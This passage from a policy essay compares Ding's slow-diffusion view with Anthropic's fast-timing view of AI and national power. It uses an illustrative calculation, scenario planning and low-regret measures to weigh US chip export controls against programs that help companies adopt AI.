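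Defense does need wide adoption. With Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as they averaged per month in 2025. Ding notes that many of their systems also turned out to be fairly well protected already, and he is not convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders. But Firefox belongs to one organization with skilled engineers and can update itself on users' computers, while hospitals and water utilities often run old software that they don't want to interrupt.

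Suppose American companies get such a model eight months before China does, and software makers use it to fix 1,000 serious flaws within three months. If 30 percent of hospitals take a year to install the fixes, those hospitals will still be exposed when Chinese hackers get a similar model. Some attackers won't need one, because a published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. A country's diffusion capacity therefore determines how much of the time gained from a frontier lead its defenders can use.

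### Results that would count against each side

Ding suggests that AI might affect national power in ten years or later, while Anthropic expects transformative systems in 2028. Before the end of the decade, we should begin to see which prediction is closer to the truth.

Rapid productivity growth would be the clearest evidence against Ding. American productivity grew by about 3 percent a year during the computer boom of the late 1990s. If it grew by 4 or 5 percent a year for several years before 2030, and businesses such as insurers and machine shops contributed much of the gain, AI would have broken the historical pattern. Higher profits at AI companies would not be enough, because both the leading-sector view and the diffusion view allow for them. It would also count against him if small manufacturers with a good AI agent reorganized their work as successfully as similar firms that also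 had a human adviser.

If the United States enforced strict controls and the compute gap widened to around twelve times, but Chinese frontier models were still only seven or eight months behind in 2028, compute would not be producing the lead Anthropic predicts. Anthropic's forecast would also look wrong if the acceleration METR measured turned out to be a one-time gain from reinforcement learning. A delay until 2029 or 2030 would support Ding's view much less, since AI would still be arriving far faster than electricity did.

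The United States could also get its 12-to-24-month lead and gain little from it. American companies might grow no faster than their Chinese competitors, and the armed forces might spend most of the lead testing systems and rewriting procedures. In that case, Ding's account of slow adoption would have held up even though Anthropic had been right about models.

Military results need to be judged separately. If most of an army's units were using a new targeting model effectively within a year, that would be strong evidence against Ding and Dafoe's theory, but fielding the model in one experimental unit within weeks would be little evidence either way. A single devastating cyberattack by a small team with a better model would show that Ding's account of economic growth was the wrong basis for deciding whether to restrict chips, though it would not refute the account itself.

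## How should a government choose while the timing is unknown?

The US government has to set its policy on chips and adoption before any of these results arrive, but it can decide the two separately. Chip controls reduce the compute available to Chinese companies, while training programs and business advisers help American companies use AI. Anthropic's proposals focus mainly on controls, and Ding's on adoption.

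A government can do both. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, recommend strict export controls along with tax credits and grants to bring AI and robots into manufacturing, logistics and energy. It can also do neither. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, describes skeptics who would spend money on AI only where the benefits are beyond dispute. They doubt the value of allied chip controls, partly because they hope China will overinvest in AI.

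FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favors strict export controls, argues that the controls give the United States time to deploy its AI faster than China can deploy its own. If so, a government that restricts chip exports has an extra reason to spend on adoption, because the time helps little unless American companies use it to adopt AI.

### Where the two policies conflict

Controls can hurt adoption by reducing chipmakers' revenue. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* warns that controls could needlessly cut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. Nvidia spends part of its revenue on developing better chips, which American companies would use too. But chips are scarce now, and Fist, Khan and colleagues point out in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that every chip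 sold to China is one fewer for American organizations. While the shortage lasts, Nvidia can probably sell most of the chips it can't sell to China to other buyers. If demand fell, the controls would cost it more revenue and no longer free up chips that Americans needed.

The conflict is more direct with visas, because an engineer who is denied one cannot help an American company adopt AI. Webster wants the United States to keep its access to skilled foreign workers no matter how fast AI develops. Washington can restrict chips without turning those workers away.

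Efforts to protect a frontier lead can also keep new models from American users. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) report that in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign access to two models and barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6. Both restrictions were later lifted, but until OpenAI could release GPT-5.6, most American businesses could not use it either.

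China can also retaliate. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* highlights Beijing's countermeasures in critical minerals and rare earths. Many industrial robots have motors with rare-earth magnets, so a shortage could slow factory automation, where the United States is already behind.

The effect on officials' attention is harder to measure, but it may extend to private investors. In their Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman observe that companies expect favorable treatment when senior officials call AI leadership a national priority. If those officials talk mostly about who has the best model, they may draw private money toward training models and away from deploying them.

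### An illustrative calculation

The dispute over the controls depends mainly on timing and substitution. An example with invented numbers shows how the two interact. Suppose the controls gain the United States 10 points while they limit China's compute, but lose it 5 points once Chinese substitutes mature, because American companies have lost customers and Washington has lost leverage. Each figure is then multiplied by the share of AI's strategic effect (its effect on the balance of economic and military power) that falls in that period.

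If 80 percent of the effect comes early, the result is 10 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.2, or +7. If only 10 percent comes early, it is 10 × 0.1 − 5 × 0.9, or −3.5. Controls break even when a third of the effect comes early. If the government does not know which of these two cases it is in, controls break even when it gives the 80 percent case a one-in-three chance, because a third of 7 equals two-thirds of 3.5.

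| Early gain | Later loss | Result if 80% comes early | Result if 10% comes early | Early share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | +7 | −3.5 | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | +7.8 | +0.1 | 9% |
| 5 | 5 | +3 | −4 | 50% |

If the later loss is only 1, controls are worthwhile in both cases, though barely in the slow one. Poor enforcement weakens the case for them. If smuggling halves the early gain and Chinese chipmakers still benefit just as much from the controls, half of AI's effect has to come early for the controls to be worthwhile.

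An adoption program worth 3 points would add 3 to any of these results, apart from the conflicts described above. Washington can therefore help companies use AI before it settles the argument about chips.

ICLE (2025), a law and economics research center, calls the debate over timing fundamental. One side expects transformative AI in two or three years, and the other expects it in a decade or more. In an issue brief, ICLE also raises the question of how many chips China will be able to make by then. Brookings argued for looser controls on the assumption that AI progress had leveled off, which now looks wrong because Epoch and METR both found progress accelerating in 2026. Slow adoption would be a better argument for looser controls.

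Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that strict controls would now add little to China's drive for self-sufficiency, because Beijing knows Washington could cut off its chips at any time and will subsidize its own industry regardless. If that is right, the later loss from controls would be small. The argument is stronger today than it would have been in 2022, because even if the first controls pushed Chinese companies toward Huawei, lifting them now would not undo Huawei's gains. A government choosing now should therefore count only the further substitution that continued controls would cause.

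Alternating between bans and sales could be worse than keeping to either policy. Chinese buyers would keep preparing for the next ban, so the later loss from a ban would remain, and the chips they bought between bans would reduce the early gain. Chatham House calls Washington's inconsistency "the worst of both worlds", mainly because it makes planning difficult for companies and countries in the supply chain.

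A forum post, *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, objects more broadly to trying to win through chips. It argues that chip production policy comes too late if powerful AI is near, and that if it is far off, the country that benefits most from AI will win. But much of AI's effect could fall between those extremes. A ban on finished chips can hold back Chinese AI within a year or two, about the time a developer needs to install new chips and train a model on them. In the example, controls are still worth +1 if 40 percent of the effect comes early. After discussion with readers, the post's author accepted that export controls probably do matter.

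### Planning for several futures

Sullivan and Feldman suggest a way to make such decisions without predicting the future. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether rivals will find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier or planning to imitate. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

Sullivan set out the aim of the first chip controls as Biden's national security adviser, but his essay with Feldman treats controls as more useful in some scenarios than in others. If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman would enforce controls as tightly as possible and consider a government effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. If AI levels off but is still hard to copy, they would keep the controls to slow a racing China and push AI into American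 industry and the armed forces. If AI levels off and is easy to copy, they expect less benefit from controls, which in extreme cases could hurt American efforts to win foreign markets.

The value of chip controls also depends on why copying is easy. Sullivan and Feldman consider the controls essentially useless if China has good chips of its own, but controls can still gain time if Chinese developers are catching up through theft or distillation.

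The framework helps less with the diffusion view, because Sullivan and Feldman mostly use "diffusion" to mean the spread of American systems abroad, and none of their three questions covers how quickly ordinary companies adopt AI. In the world they compare to earlier technologies, they would focus on making American and allied systems the default for industry worldwide, while Ding would start with businesses at home. A fourth question about the speed of domestic adoption would double the number of worlds, but it would separate the two issues on which Ding and Anthropic disagree.

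Sullivan and Feldman recommend that officials start with the most likely world and test each policy against it. Officials should then check whether the policy also works in other worlds, whether they could reverse it, and how much damage it would do if they had guessed the wrong world. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) give more weight to the hardest cases. They note that recent presidents could see many dangerous trends coming but mostly failed to plan for the most challenging forms those trends could take.

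Giving the fast case extra weight can change the decision. If an official counted the result in that case double, because a lost lead might be impossible to recover, controls in the original example would break even at a one-in-five chance of fast timing instead of one in three. But the slow case also has a bad outcome, in which China makes all the chips it needs and sells them around the world, so planning for the worst does not necessarily mean assuming that AI will arrive soon.

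The RAND paper *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) sets out six model strategies. An AI-written summary from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, lists their aims as technological leadership, domestic diffusion, a central place in global AI networks, safety, shared benefits for Americans, and shared benefits for the world. Leadership and diffusion are separate strategies, but a government could combine them.

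Mazarr and Agachi also identify several "no-regret steps" as a starting point for a national strategy. In a later RAND newsletter, Mazarr recommends building AI expertise in government, spreading AI skills through society and combining the use of AI with reforms that reduce bureaucracy. These measures would be useful at either speed, although most would take years to have much effect.

### Measures for both fast and slow timing

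Fist and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, offer a much more specific list. They call a measure low-regret only if it meets five criteria. For example, it must cost little or bring clear benefits even if AI never automates its own research, and it must slow the adoption of existing AI as little as possible.

Their 23 measures include tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines. They estimate that the United States has 50 to 100 times China's capacity to produce AI compute, but that American companies have only about 10 times as much compute as Chinese ones. They attribute the smaller ratio to licensed sales, smuggling, foreign factories and cloud rental. They think stricter controls, better protection against distillation and theft, and faster data-center construction could extend an eight-month American lead in models to more than two years.

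A tighter ban on finished chips does not clearly meet their own standard. If AI affects the economy slowly and the ban speeds up China's shift to its own chips, the United States could give up a large market for little benefit. Limits on chipmaking machines are safer if AI's effects are slow, because they hold back that shift, at least until Chinese toolmakers catch up.

Connecting new power plants to the grid quickly is a clearer example of a low-regret measure, because the government would need to do it whether the race is short or long. Fist and colleagues cite a projection that data centers could use 9 to 17 percent of American electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5 percent in 2024. They support a bill that would let power plants connect sooner if they agreed to reduce their output when lines were congested. Webster expects a short race to require huge sites for training models and a long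 one to require smaller data centers closer to users, so building a huge training site is a bet that the race will be short.

Better cybersecurity would also help at either speed. Fist and colleagues propose Operation Patchlight, a three-year program that would use frontier AI to find and fix flaws in open-source software before attackers exploit them. A July 2026 RAND paper describes resilience and risk management as a hedge against several uncertainties about AI, and argues that they could give a country an advantage if damaging AI incidents become more common.

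| Measure | If most of AI's effect comes within a few years | If most of it comes over decades |
|---|---|---|
| Faster grid connections | Power for training and AI research | Power for everyday use by businesses |
| Repairs to common software | Protection before more attackers have strong models | Fewer break-ins |
| Admitting and training engineers | More AI researchers | More people who can help ordinary companies |
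| Limits on chipmaking machines | A wider compute gap | Slower substitution, unless Chinese toolmakers catch up |
| Ban on finished chips | A wider compute gap | A possible net loss from faster substitution |
| Large chip sales to China | More compute for Chinese developers | More revenue, and perhaps slower substitution |
| A Manhattan Project for AI | Possibly a lasting lead | A very expensive mistake |

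Webster argues that the United States might have to cut or cancel programs for new fighter jets and submarines to pay for an all-out race to AGI. If AGI did not arrive, the United States could have spent hundreds of billions of dollars while China strengthened its lead in manufacturing. Webster therefore prefers to plan for a long race and prepare to speed up.

### When to change course

To know when to speed up, the government needs information held mostly by AI companies. Fist and colleagues propose giving CAISI, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and placing some of its staff in those companies. If AI research kept accelerating without another new training method, Washington would have reason to tighten the controls. If models kept improving but insurers and machine shops still made little use of them in 2028, Washington should give more weight to the controls'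 later drawbacks and to the problems that keep companies from using AI well.

A leading Chinese model trained entirely on Chinese chips with Chinese memory would be a stronger sign of substitution than Huawei's market share, which can rise simply because Nvidia sells less. So would large-scale production of advanced chips on Chinese lithography machines. By the time either happened, the controls would have lost much of their value, and American companies might have lost their chance to win back Chinese customers. An official who expects slow timing should therefore watch Chinese memory production and consider allowing more chip sales before the substitutes mature.

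In a long competition, an unnecessary ban on chip sales can do more lasting damage than an unwise sale. Washington cannot recall chips that it has let China buy, but they wear out or become obsolete within several years. If a ban leads Chinese engineers to master a new manufacturing process, they will still know it after the ban ends. But if most of AI's effect comes in the next five years, the chips could stay useful for the whole period that matters.

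The rules also need regular revision because chips improve. It would take about 760 H200s to reach the threshold in the November 2026 rule, but only about 76 chips with ten times the H200's processing power, so a fixed threshold would cover smaller and smaller groups of chips over time. In the Asia Society essay, the analyst Paul Triolo argues for clearer definitions and thresholds that adapt to the industry, and ICLE also calls for flexible controls. Frequent changes could worsen the uncertainty that Chatham House complains about. The Commerce Department could reduce that uncertainty by announcing when it will review each threshold and what evidence would lead it to tighten or loosen the rule.

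The government should not wait for the same certainty before supporting adoption. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the example of Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s and would be worse off today if it had not. Officials can tighten a chip rule within months if AI advances faster than expected, but a community college cannot produce experienced instructors that quickly.
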